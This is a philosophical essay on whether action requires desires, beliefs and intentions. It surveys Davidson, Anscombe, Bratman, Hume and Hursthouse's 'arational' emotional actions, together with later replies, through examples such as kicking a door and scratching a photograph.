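# Does Agency Require Desires and Intentions, or Can Passion and Skill Be Enough?

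## The standard account of action: beliefs, desires and intentions

Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity, as opposed to merely undergoing events. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg jerks, the patient would say that his leg moved rather than that he moved it. A footballer who kicks a ball towards the goal is acting, and she can say why she kicked it. A man who kicks a door after losing an argument is clearly acting too, though he might have no answer if someone asked what he hoped to achieve.

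Philosophers have mostly built their theories of action around cases like the footballer's. These theories rightly exclude the reflex, but they have trouble with the angry kick. The dominant theory, called "the standard account" here, is also known as the causal theory, the standard theory or the standard story of action. It holds that behaviour is action when beliefs, desires or intentions that make sense of it cause it in the right way. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this claim, and no explanation of "in the right way" is generally accepted.

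### Davidson's primary reason

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the account its best-known form in a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He asked how an agent's own reason for acting explains the action. He answered that anyone who does something for a reason has "some sort of pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind" and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. A pro-attitude is any state of favouring an outcome or a kind of action, and philosophers often just call it a "desire". Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the agent's primary reason. The paper became famous for his claim that the primary reason causes the action.

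The standard account brings in causes to explain what acting for a reason involves beyond having the reason and doing the thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. If he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Something must make the haircut the reason he went, and Davidson thought that causation was the only candidate anyone had produced.

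Many of Davidson's contemporaries, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that reasons explain an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, not by causing it. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. He is approaching a corner, and he knows that he ought to signal and how to do it. Davidson replied that a driver could be in that situation and know those things, yet raise his arm for another reason, such as to wave to a friend. Melden also argued that wanting to signal can't cause signalling, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and these two are connected by their meaning. But a sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, and the sun and the burn are still distinct.

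Another objection is that wants and beliefs are standing states, and states don't trigger anything. Davidson replied that people often cite states as causes, as when they say a plate broke because it had a crack. There is usually an event involved too. For example, the driver's arm rises when the driver notices the corner coming up.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning the consensus that reasons do not cause actions, and many now regard his view as obviously true. It is not quite obvious, because some philosophers think that an explanation by reasons cites a goal and no cause. They identify the real reason by asking what the person would have done had things been different. For example, if Mary would have eaten the asparagus even without the taste, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she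 ate it for her health. Causalists ask what makes these counterfactuals true, if not the causal role of her desires. Their opponents answer that purposive behaviour has its own structure, which needs no causal backing, and the argument tends not to get any further.

### One event under several descriptions

In the most useful example from Davidson's 1963 paper, a man comes home, flips the switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler, since he didn't know anyone was there.

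By Davidson's definition, a primary reason why an agent did something under a given description must consist of a pro-attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property. The man's action has a property he favours and believes it to have when it is described as "turning on the light", but not when it is described as "alerting the burglar", so he did not alert the burglar intentionally.

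He did alert him, though. In a later paper, "Agency", Davidson proposed that a person is the agent of an event if there is at least one description under which she did it intentionally. Someone who tips coffee out of her cup on purpose, knowing it is coffee, spills the coffee intentionally. If she thinks the cup holds tea, she doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still her action because she meant to tip out what was in the cup. If someone jogs her hand and the coffee spills, spilling it is not her action. So whether she did something intentionally depends on how it is described, but it is her action under every description as long as she did it intentionally under one.

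Some cases fall in between. Ferrero, in *Intention*, imagines an electrician who flips the switch to test a circuit. She knows the bulb will light up the room and doesn't care. Unlike the man with the burglar, she illuminates the room knowingly, but that isn't her aim, and Davidson's definition doesn't make clear whether she does it intentionally.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe already used the idea of an action "under a description" in *Intention* (1957), the book from which much of this debate descends. In a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's teaching essay *Anscombe's Intention*, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but be unaware that he is doing the other things.

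### Anscombe's question "Why?"

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if one can ask the agent "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off the table and explains that a face at the window made her jump has named a cause of what happened but no reason for doing it. A killer's answer "He killed my father" does give a reason, even though it too refers to a past event. An agent can also reject the question by saying "I was not aware I was doing that", as the man at the light switch would if a policeman asked him why he had warned the burglar.

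The answers often form a chain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* sets out Anscombe's example of a man working a pump handle. Why is he moving his arm up and down? He is pumping water. Why is he pumping it? He is pumping it to replenish the house's supply. In Anscombe's version someone has poisoned the source, and if the man knows this and intends the people in the house to drink the water, the chain extends to their deaths. Each answer redescribes the same arm movements in terms of a more distant result.

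Anscombe took this to reveal an order among descriptions rather than a process in the man's head. On her view, a motive is not a cause. She and Davidson agree that action is to be understood through intentional action, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons, but they disagree about whether reasons are causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the shared part the "standard conception" and reserves "standard theory" for the causal part, which a critic can reject while accepting the standard conception.

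Anscombe counted an action as intentional even if the agent, asked "Why?", answers "No particular reason" or "I was just doodling". The question still applies, she thought, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" still applies when the answer is "None". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails because asking someone for her reason presupposes that she has one, while asking how much money there is doesn't presuppose that there is any. "No reason" therefore corrects the question instead of answering it. If O'Brien is right, a person idly drumming her fingers on the table can be doing so intentionally and for no reason.

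Davidson instead took the answer "for no reason" to mean no *further* reason beyond wanting to do it. But O'Brien's drummer doesn't particularly want to drum. One can insist that she must want to a little, or she wouldn't be doing it, though it is fair to ask how anyone could know that.

### Intention, intentional, intentionality

*Intention*, *intentional* and *intentionality* mean different things. An intention is a commitment to doing something, which settles the question of what to do and guides the doing. An action is intentional if the agent does it on purpose, under at least one description that she would recognise. Intentionality is a technical term for being about or directed at something. The belief that snow is white has intentionality because it is about snow, even though believing is not something we do on purpose. Philosophers call beliefs and desires of this sort propositional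 attitudes, meaning attitudes to the kind of thing a sentence expresses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Belief"). Many writers on action, however, use "the intentionality of an action" to mean only that someone did it intentionally.

In 1963 Davidson denied that intentions are states of mind. He thought that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes the churchgoing more fully, in terms of a pro-attitude and a belief. On his view, the word "intention" doesn't refer to anything, just as "sake" doesn't in "he did it for his mother's sake".

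The difficulty is that people intend to do things they have not yet begun. Davidson's later example is someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. There is no action to redescribe, yet the person has the intention, so it must be a state of some kind. It would be odd if that state disappeared when someone does start building. Anscombe had distinguished three uses of the idea of intention: intending to act, acting intentionally, and acting with an intention. Davidson had expected the first to be easy to explain, but he came to think it was the basic one. As Ferrero recounts, he ended up identifying intentions with a kind of all-out judgement in favour of an action.

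Michael Bratman went further, arguing that desires and beliefs, however combined, do not settle what to do. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet go a year without seeing one because she has not formed the intention to go. Once she intends to go, she stops treating the matter as open. She works out when to leave the office on Tuesday and turns down a lunch that would clash. In Bratman's terms, intentions control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs into further reasoning.

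Ties between options provide the best case for distinguishing intentions from desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman points out that people sometimes decide in advance on one of several equally attractive options. Someone who likes two trains equally and picks the 9.15 need not want that train any more than before, or believe anything new about its merits. But something about her has changed, because she now sets her alarm by it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) therefore treats intentions as parts of usually incomplete plans that coordinate a person's activities over time.

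Most philosophers of action now agree that intentions are more than desires plus beliefs. In the common version of the standard account, desire and belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement. Some philosophers disagree. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that intentions are just desires and beliefs against objections based on the features Bratman cites. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that an intention is only a belief about what one will do, based on practical reasoning.

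This makes the account more believable in the dentist and train examples. It is less clear how it helps with the man who kicked the door without planning to. Davidson accepted that people do many things intentionally without first forming an intention, so a defender of the account would have to say that the man's intention began with the kick.

### The climber who lets go

A movement can be caused by a desire and a belief that make sense of it and still not be an action. Davidson himself gave the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought of wanting this unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls.

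The case meets every condition of the 1963 account. He had a pro-attitude and a belief about what would satisfy it, and together they caused a movement of the kind he favoured. But he didn't let go on purpose, and his letting go may have been no more an action than the knee jerk was. It doesn't help to add that the attitudes must first cause a further desire to loosen his hold there and then, because that desire could unnerve him in the same way.

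Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another variety, the agent does act, but the result comes about in a freakish way. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but he doesn't seem to have killed his enemy intentionally, given how the death came about.

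One promising way to handle the pigs case is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. The climber case is harder. Alfred Mele proposes that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with no fit of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, but the nervous climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt thought the more basic mistake was to look at what comes before a movement, when what matters is whether the agent guides it as it happens.

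Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, notes that the 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, so the climber does not refute it. Ferrero likewise doubts that Davidson's own view is in danger, because Davidson never promised to define action in purely causal terms. That seems right about Davidson, but the problem remains for those of his successors who did promise such a definition. Frankfurt's remedy, if correct, also raises a problem for the standard account, because a skilled player has plenty of guidance during a movement and nothing in the idea of guidance requires a desire to provide it.

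### How wide is a pro-attitude?

Davidson's pro-attitudes include desires, urges, promptings, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals. They can be lasting, like a lifelong love of children, or brief, like a sudden fancy that prompts a single act. The person need not think the act is worth doing. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally do it, without ever believing it was a good idea.

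Davidson chose the broad term "pro-attitude" deliberately. Stuart Hampshire had objected that we need not use the word "want" in every full statement of someone's reasons, and Davidson agreed that "want" was too narrow. Critics say the account survives only because the new term is so broad. If acting on purpose is enough to show that someone had a pro-attitude towards the action, then no example could count against the claim that action requires a desire, and it is hard to see what we learn from the claim.

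The critics have a point, but Davidson had a partial reply. He argued that desires cannot be defined by the actions they explain, because they also show in the person's feelings and other actions. So the claim that the man at the door wanted to damage it could turn out to be false. If he did want to damage it, he should be a little disappointed to find it unmarked. If he doesn't care, we can say only that he wanted to kick it, and the critics have a case against that weaker claim.

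Davidson thought the standard account could easily handle emotions. Claustrophobia gives a man's reason for leaving a party because people want to get away from what they fear, and a jealous poisoner wants, among other things, to harm his rival. Fear and jealousy come with aims, which is perhaps why Davidson chose them. It is less obvious what aim a man has when he takes his anger out on a door. Hume, whose "passions" include desires, would have said only that a passion moved the man. Rosalind Hursthouse has argued that such acts are intentional although the agent does them for no reason.

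### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who argue about the angry kick tend to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether action needs a desire at all, whether the desire must represent a goal, and whether the agent must be aware of it.

On whether action needs a desire, the standard account says yes, in the broad sense of "desire" just described.

The standard account normally also holds that the desire must represent a goal. A representation is an inner state that stands for how things are or are to be, and that can be wrong or go unfulfilled. The wish to turn on the light fits this well. Any of an indefinite number of actions would satisfy it, as Davidson observed, so something has to determine which ones count. But one could accept that action needs a desire and deny that the desire must represent a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of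 Philosophy entry on agency, the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which push an animal towards food or shelter without representing either.

On Davidson's account, the desire behind an action need not be conscious. He thought that people usually know what they want without needing evidence, but that they can be wrong. Someone who poisons Charles may believe that she is sparing him pain when really she wants him out of the way. In a 1978 paper, Davidson wrote that a person who acts with an intention must have attitudes from which he could have reasoned his way to the action, *had he been aware of them* and had the time.

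Awareness of the action is a separate matter. Davidson describes a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies who can't tell whether he is succeeding. The man may be making them intentionally without knowing it. Yet Davidson also said that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, if only as trying. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, emphasizes that remark. On the usual reading, Davidson thought that only the causal history of a movement matters. Hunter thinks he sided with Anscombe, who held that people know their own intentional actions without having to observe them. Hunter admits that the climber is a problem for his reading, because if Davidson had agreed with Anscombe, he could simply have said that the man didn't know he was letting go.

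### All agency, or one kind of it?

Some defenders of the standard account present it as a theory of all agency. They hold that agents act only by acting intentionally or by doing things that derive from intentional actions, such as unintentionally alerting a burglar. Others claim only that the account describes intentional agency, which they consider one kind among several.

Ants build nests and cats stalk birds, and they seem to act in a way that a fire burning a log does not. Davidson held that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires in the full sense. If he is right, the ambitious claim implies that ants and cats do not act at all, which is hard to accept. On the modest claim, they can have a simpler kind of agency, perhaps one that involves no mental states. But the standard account then explains only one important variety of agency, rather than agency in general.

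It also changes what an objection has to show. If someone's tongue wanders round her mouth while she reads the paper, and we agree that she is moving it, that is a problem for the view that all agency is intentional, but not for the modest claim. A counterexample to the modest claim would have to be something a person does on purpose that isn't caused by a desire and belief of hers. The finger-drummer and the man at the door are the likeliest candidates so far.

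## Acting from passion or emotion without a further purpose

When a man kicks a door after losing an argument, his anger clearly helps explain the kick. It might work through a desire and a belief that produce the kick, as the standard account describes, or it might move him more directly. Philosophers who favour the first explanation are usually called Humeans, after David Hume, although his own view was rather different.

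### Hume on reason and the passions

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), attacked the idea that reason and passion fight over what a person does, and that a good person lets reason win. He used "passion" for any emotion or felt inclination, including desires. He thought that reason could not even take part in such a fight, and he argued for this in steps:

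1. Reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out from experience what causes what.
2. Working out relations between ideas never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts.
3. Finding out what causes what doesn't move anyone by itself either. People feel drawn to what promises pleasure and averse to what threatens pain, and these feelings spread to the causes and effects that reasoning discovers. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would not care about the connection between them.
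4. So reasoning alone never produces an action.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back an impulse.
6. Reasoning has no impulse of its own to supply, so it can't hold back a passion.

Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought people could use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but that reasoning alone couldn't make them want it.

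Yet people do seem to restrain their passions by thinking. A woman who is furious with her boss may say nothing because she judges that speaking up would get her fired. Hume would say that a second passion restrains her, one so calm that she mistakes it for reason. He thought that such "calm desires" are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". They include instincts, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general appetite for what is good. Reasoning also produces no noticeable emotion, so people confuse the two. Violent passions, such as rage at an injury or fear of an immediate danger, are easy to notice. Calm passions can still be powerful, and Hume took "strength of mind" to mean that they prevail over the violent ones.

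The problem with this answer is that if the main evidence for a calm passion is its effects, Hume can explain any act of self-control by crediting the person with one more passion. Critics make the same complaint about Davidson's very wide notion of a pro-attitude. Still, the answer makes clear that, for Hume, a passion can move someone who hardly notices it.

### Is anger about anything?

Hume also argued that passions cannot conflict with reason because they represent nothing. He called a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. A belief represents things as being a certain way and is false if they are not that way. Hume wrote that his being angry no more referred to anything else than his being thirsty, ill or over five feet tall. Since anger copies nothing, it can't be false. It can rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose a useless means,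 but then the belief is unreasonable, not the anger. Hume concluded that a man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

But anger is always at someone or about something, unlike being five feet tall. Hume's own examples count against him. A few paragraphs later he describes how an injury makes him resent the person responsible and want *that person* to suffer, apart from any advantage to himself. A defender of Hume might say that the thought of the other person only accompanies and causes the anger. But then it is hard to see what makes the feeling anger at that person, rather than a bad feeling that happens to come on while one is thinking of them.

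Hume didn't need such a strong claim, because his argument works just as well if passions are about things but, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false. Modern philosophers make this weaker point by talking about *direction of fit*. Someone who believes that an open door is shut is wrong and should give up her belief, but if she only wants it to be shut, there is nothing wrong with her desire, and she can go and shut the door. Michael Smith, a leading modern Humean, explains the difference by what tends to happen when a person perceives that something isn't so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to persist and dispose her to bring it about.

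A desire of this kind represents a goal, which is a state of affairs that the person is to bring about. If Hume meant what he said about anger, passions as he understood them represent nothing. He and the modern Humeans agree that action needs a desire in the broad sense, and that the agent need not be aware of it, but they seem to disagree about whether the desire must represent a goal. "Humean" now names the view that every intentional action is caused by a desire for some outcome together with a belief about how to get it, though Hume may never have held that view.

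### Hursthouse's arational actions

In "Arational Actions" (1991), the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued that many ordinary emotional actions don't fit the modern Humean view. Her examples include rumpling someone's hair out of love, jumping up and down for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, throwing an "uncooperative" tin opener out of the window, kicking a door in anger, rolling in a dead wife's clothes out of grief, and gouging holes in a hated person's photograph.

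Hursthouse called an action arational if the agent does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen 2015) points out that she thought most, but not necessarily all, actions of these kinds are arational. For example, a father might rumple his child's hair in order to show affection. Arational actions are also not the same as irrational ones. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, agrees with Hursthouse that many of them are not contrary to anything the agent has reason to do.

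Hursthouse did not deny that the agent has a desire. The woman who rumples her lover's hair just wants to. Her examples are therefore compatible with the claim that action needs a desire. She thought the agent lacks the belief that the action is a way of getting something they want.

One can always make up such a belief, but Hursthouse said it would have to be "something absurd". *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* (Bloom 2010) gives the example of someone tearing up a photograph, who would have to believe that the photograph is the person it shows. *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory* (Speaks 2004) describes a man who kicks his refrigerator. He wants it to work properly, but he doesn't believe that kicking it will fix it.

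Hursthouse considered two more sensible proposals. The agent might want to express her emotion and believe that the action will express it, or she might want pleasure and believe that the action will bring some. Hursthouse rejected both because people often jump for joy without thinking of expressing their joy or enjoying the jump. One could answer that letting emotions out is usually good for people and that they have some inkling of this as they do it. That may be true of a good cry, but it is less convincing for someone who smashes his own furniture and regrets it five minutes later.

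Another reply is to deny that these people act intentionally. Bloom, writing as an undergraduate in defence of Davidson, distinguishes people who have recognised what they are feeling from people who haven't. Someone who knows he is angry can want to express his anger, so a desire and a belief explain what he does. Someone who hasn't yet recognised his anger can't want to express it, so Bloom counts his outburst as unintentional, much like swatting a mosquito. The remaining case is a man who knows he is angry and punches his computer monitor even though he doesn't think this will express his anger. Bloom calls that compulsion, but it sounds more like ordinary bad temper.

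People can also control what they do before they have named what they feel. Bennett points out that a person is clearly in control when she ruffles a child's hair. He adds that people learn many of these behaviours, such as punching the air and yelling, which is a rather masculine way of showing joy.

In *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, Müller and Wong describe four features that philosophers usually expect an action to have: the agent controls it, is aware of doing it, does it as a means to some end, and does it in light of something that seems to count in its favour. Hursthouse's examples involve control and awareness, but philosophers disagree about whether they also involve an end and a reason.

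### Smith's belief and Goldie's wish

Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked an obvious belief. The widower wants to roll around in his dead wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. This belief is not absurd, and the same explanation applies to the door and the photograph.

Smith admitted that this explains very little, since we still want to know why anyone would *want* to roll around in the clothes. He appealed to grief to explain that. Grief disposes people to cry, dwell on memories, and seek out and hold things that remind them of the dead person. In his view, grief explains where the desire came from, while the desire and the belief explain why the rolling is something the man does and not something that happens to him.

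Adam Kovach and Craig DeLancey objected that if grief already disposes people to do such things, the desire and belief are superfluous. Müller and Wong also report the complaint that some outbursts happen too fast for anyone to form a desire and a belief and combine them. This complaint is weaker against Humeans who, like Davidson, don't require agents to reason before they act.

Peter Goldie thought Smith had started from the wrong desire. Suppose Jane hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in Joan's photograph. Her hatred immediately explains why she would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but not why she would want to damage a piece of paper. Goldie suggested that civilised constraints stop Jane from attacking Joan and leave her with a wish, which is a desire together with a tendency to imagine its satisfaction. She acts out on the picture what she would like to do to Joan.

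This story is more illuminating than Smith's, but it has a gap. Jane could imagine scratching out Joan's eyes while sitting quietly in a chair. To explain why the wish leads her to scratch the picture, Goldie seems to need a desire to scratch it, which is the desire he found puzzling. The story also doesn't cover the door, unless the door stands for someone. Goldie conceded that in such cases the better explanation is probably Hursthouse's, that the person was simply in the grip of the emotion.

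### Two widowers and a dead dog

Scarantino and Nielsen argue that belief-desire pairs are neither sufficient nor necessary for emotional action. Their counterexample to sufficiency is a widower who has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes and regularly rolls around in them without grief or any other emotion. He has the same desire and belief that Smith attributes to the grieving widower, so the pair alone cannot make the grieving man's action emotional.

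Smith could accept this, because he offered the desire and belief to explain why the rolling is an action, and both widowers are acting. Scarantino and Nielsen think a good theory should also explain what makes the behaviour emotional. That seems reasonable, but a Humean can leave that explanation to psychologists.

Their argument against necessity is stronger. They borrow DeLancey's example of a man enraged at a vicious dog that attacked his daughter. He shoots the dog and keeps shooting long after it is clearly dead. If he were shooting because he wanted to kill the dog and believed that shooting would do it, he should have stopped. A Humean can say that he wanted to *shoot* the dog, which he can still do after it dies. But then the Humean is choosing the desire to match whatever the man does.

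The same thing happens in a milder form with fear. Someone who believes that snow may bring down the roof and wants to save his family, but is not afraid, will judge how likely a collapse is, collect what they need and leave by the best exit. A frightened man may mistake an ordinary crack for the start of the collapse, forget the children's coats, trip over things and shout confusing instructions. Scarantino and Nielsen think Hursthouse conceded too much when she allowed that a desire and a belief explain ordinary actions out of fear, such as running from a bull.

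Humeans might say that a frightened or grieving person just has a stronger desire. Scarantino and Nielsen answer that nobody has shown that a widower who rolls in clothes out of grief has a stronger desire than a fetishist who does the same. Both desires are strong enough to cause the action, and the fetishist's may be just as vivid and absorbing.

### Feelings and urges

In a 2003 paper, Sabine Döring proposed that the feeling in an emotion itself moves a person to act. On her view, an emotion involves both evaluating its object and a feeling, which she calls its affect. To fear something is to evaluate it as dangerous, which supplies an end, getting away from it. To grieve a death is to evaluate it as a loss, but this supplies no end, because nothing the bereaved person can do would change the world to suit his grief. The affect moves the person in both cases, and when the emotion supplies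 no end, the result is the kind of action Hursthouse described.

But many feelings don't move people to act, such as Scarantino and Nielsen's example of feeling a ceiling fan blow air through one's hair. Döring would presumably say that this isn't an emotional feeling, but then she needs to explain what gives emotional feelings their force. Hursthouse didn't explain why emotions move people, and Döring leaves the force of the feeling unexplained in much the same way.

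Scarantino and Nielsen instead identify emotions with urges that take priority. They draw on the psychologist Nico Frijda, who described emotions as states of readiness for a certain kind of action. Each emotion has a characteristic goal, which in fear is to avoid something dangerous and in anger is to remove an obstacle that one blames. These urges interrupt whatever else the person is doing, persist through interruptions and take over her attention. She still has some control over whether and how to act on them, but the stronger the urge, the less control she has.

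They then sort Hursthouse's examples. Rumpling a lover's hair is a direct way of achieving the closeness that love seeks. Covering one's face in the dark is an attempt to hide, which continues because the urge to hide persists even when darkness already conceals the person. The photograph, the clothes and the door are cases of displacement, a term from the study of animal behaviour. A male stickleback at the border of its territory, with tendencies both to attack a rival and to flee, may start digging instead. A lioness bitten by her cub may attack a tree trunk. Jane's values prevent her from attacking Joan, so she attacks a symbol of Joan. The widower can't be close to his wife, so he gets close to her clothes. The man at the door has no symbol in mind and is only venting his anger.

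Displacement is a helpful comparison, but it doesn't yet explain much, because biologists disagree about whether the animal's blocked motivation spills over, two conflicting motivations release a third, or the animal is just anxious. It is also doubtful that every emotional action has the goal Scarantino and Nielsen assign to it. Müller and Wong point out that people ruffle each other's hair when they are already in a close embrace and can hardly get closer. Scarantino and Nielsen say that jumping for joy communicates a readiness to interact, but that may be an evolutionary function of the jump rather than the jumper's goal.

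It is also unclear how far they have moved from the standard account. They deny that desires cause emotional actions, but Davidson counted urges and promptings as pro-attitudes, and an urge to attack the person one blames looks like a desire in that broad sense. They have dropped only the belief that the action will achieve the goal, which Hursthouse had already dropped.

### Doing justice to a situation

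Bennett thinks Hursthouse wrongly assumed that every reason for acting is a reason to use some means to an end. His main example is his grandfather's funeral, where he and his brothers had to decide whether to carry the coffin themselves or leave it to the funeral director's staff. They wanted to please their mother, and they knew that carrying the coffin was customary. But he thinks they also had a further reason to carry it, because doing so was a fitting way to honour his grandfather. It was the last thing anyone could do for him, it required care and self-control, and it seemed right for the family to take him to the end of his journey.

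On this view, an expressive action gives outward form to the agent's sense of what matters in a situation. She does it for its own sake, not to release emotion or to tell other people something. She can still do it well or badly, and have reasons for choosing one gesture over another. The later article *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021) calls these "expressive reasons".

Unlike a funeral, kicking a door leaves no time for thought, but Bennett replies that people do many things for reasons without deliberating first. He tries to show that spontaneous gestures have a similar meaning. People ruffle the hair of someone smaller, whom they literally look down on with affection. Joyful gestures go up and dejected ones go down, because up suggests power and open possibilities while down suggests resignation. He does not extend the account to all emotional behaviour and thinks it would be implausible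 for fear.

This works well for coffins and fairly well for hair. It is less clear that an angry kick has any symbolic meaning, and Müller and Wong think that people often kick things just to vent their anger. They also doubt that someone jumps for joy *in order to* do justice to the good news. It seems more accurate to call her jump a way of celebrating it. Bennett Helm draws this distinction by saying that an action can have a point without having an end. Celebration is the point of the jump, but the jump isn't a means to celebration, because it already is celebration.

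Müller and Wong accept Helm's distinction. They would count behaviour as action if it is voluntary and conscious and has a point, whether or not that point is an end. This account includes all of Hursthouse's examples, but "point" now has to cover nearly as much as "pro-attitude" did for Davidson. It would help to know what sort of voluntary, conscious behaviour would lack a point.

### Could an emotional action have no goal at all?

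Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a goal in every one of these cases. Kovach and DeLancey hold that fear makes people run away without representing safety as a goal. But a desire for safety also makes people run away, so one has to explain what having the goal would add.

One answer is that a goal determines both what a person does, since she chooses whatever she thinks will bring the goal closer, and when she stops. Someone who wants a cold beer goes to the refrigerator if she thinks there is beer in it and to the shop if she doesn't, and she stops looking once she has the beer. Anger may work differently. It may just prompt a person to move against whatever seems to be in his way, while the thing that would calm him is quite different, such as an apology from someone who slighted him that morning, and he may not know this. In that case no single representation both guides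 his behaviour and determines when it has succeeded.

Farrington, a character in James Joyce's *Dubliners*, is an example. He has got into trouble at the office, spent all his money and lost twice to a mere boy in a test of strength. He goes home and beats his son for letting the fire go out, which does nothing about his trouble at work, his lost money or his defeats.

In experiments reported in 2000, Pedersen and colleagues provoked half the participants with hard anagrams, jarring music and irritable demands to speak up. An assistant then either behaved impeccably or made some reading mistakes and politely told participants that they had scored below average. Participants thought their evaluations would affect the assistant's chances of an internship, and only those who had been both provoked and then mildly annoyed by the assistant gave a bad one. If the provocation had given people a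 goal such as regaining lost status, we would expect the provoked participants to mark down the well-behaved assistant too.

A Humean can fairly reply that provocation makes people quick to take offence, and that taking offence brings a desire to hit back. The participants also knew how to do harm with the means available, which suggests that they at least aimed to harm the assistant. Defenders of the no-goal view compare this to an aimless walk, in which the walker puts each foot somewhere in particular but the walk as a whole has no purpose. The comparison seems to fit some outbursts. It also threatens the standard account less than it first appears to, because a man with no overall goal can still want to kick the door and kick it on purpose.

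### What would make Jane stop?

One way to compare these explanations is to ask what Jane would have to learn in order to stop scratching at Joan's photograph. The philosophers mostly don't discuss this test, so the answers below are inferences from their views.

| Explanation | What moves Jane | What she would have to learn to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A simple belief-desire pair | A desire to hurt Joan and a belief that this hurts her | That it does Joan no harm |
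| Hume | Hatred, resting on what she believes about Joan | That those beliefs are false |
| Smith | A desire to scratch out the eyes in Joan's picture | That the eyes are already gone, or that the picture shows someone else |
| Goldie | A wish to scratch out Joan's real eyes | That the picture shows someone else |
| Hursthouse | Being in the grip of hatred | Anything that ends the hatred |
| Döring | The feeling of hatred | Anything that changes the feeling |
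| Scarantino and Nielsen | A blocked urge to hurt Joan | That the picture shows someone else, though she may then pick another target |
| Bennett | A sense that this gesture fits the situation | That Joan is not really her rival, or that the picture shows someone else |
| No goal | An urge to move against something | Nothing about the picture need stop her |

The simple pair fails because Jane knows that she isn't hurting Joan. The other explanations are harder to separate, since most of them imply that she would stop if she noticed she had the wrong photograph. They differ more over what happens once the eyes are gone. On Smith's account her desire is then satisfied, whereas Scarantino and Nielsen would not be surprised if she kept stabbing at the holes, like the man with the dog.

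Suppose that Jane instead learns that Joan was never her rival. Hume thought that passions give way as soon as we discover that they rest on a mistake. He wrote of wanting a fruit he believed to be delicious: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." That may be true of fruit, but fear and hatred often persist after such a discovery. Someone with a phobia of snakes may recoil from a picture of one while fully believing that the picture is harmless. If Jane carries on after learning the truth, it is hard to maintain that she is trying to do justice to the situation as she now understands it, although Bennett could say that her hatred still makes Joan seem like a rival.

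Müller and Wong side with Scarantino and Nielsen about the photograph. Scratching it is satisfying, and they think the best explanation is that Jane is symbolically fulfilling an aggressive desire against Joan. Bennett sees no need to suppose that Jane has any real desire to maim Joan. The satisfaction doesn't seem to settle the question, since people can also find it satisfying to carry a coffin well, and nobody infers that this fulfils a hidden desire.

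### Are emotions passive?

*Why are Actions but not Emotions Done Intentionally* (2023) addresses a related puzzle about emotions themselves, rather than what people do out of emotion. Its main example is Liz, a five-year-old who has been waiting for days for her cousin to arrive. She suddenly exults, smiling, with wide eyes and a racing pulse. If someone asks her why, she says that her uncle's car is coming up the drive. That is her reason for being joyful, which is different from an explanation that she is overexcited because she slept badly. Her mother could challenge her reason by telling her that her cousin has broken a leg and won't be able to play.

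Yet Liz doesn't exult intentionally; joy comes over her. Her case challenges an assumption shared by Anscombe and Davidson, that whatever someone does for a reason, she does intentionally. If this description of Liz and Hursthouse's descriptions of her own examples are correct, people can act intentionally for no reason, as in Hursthouse's examples, and can also respond to a reason without doing so intentionally, as Liz does.

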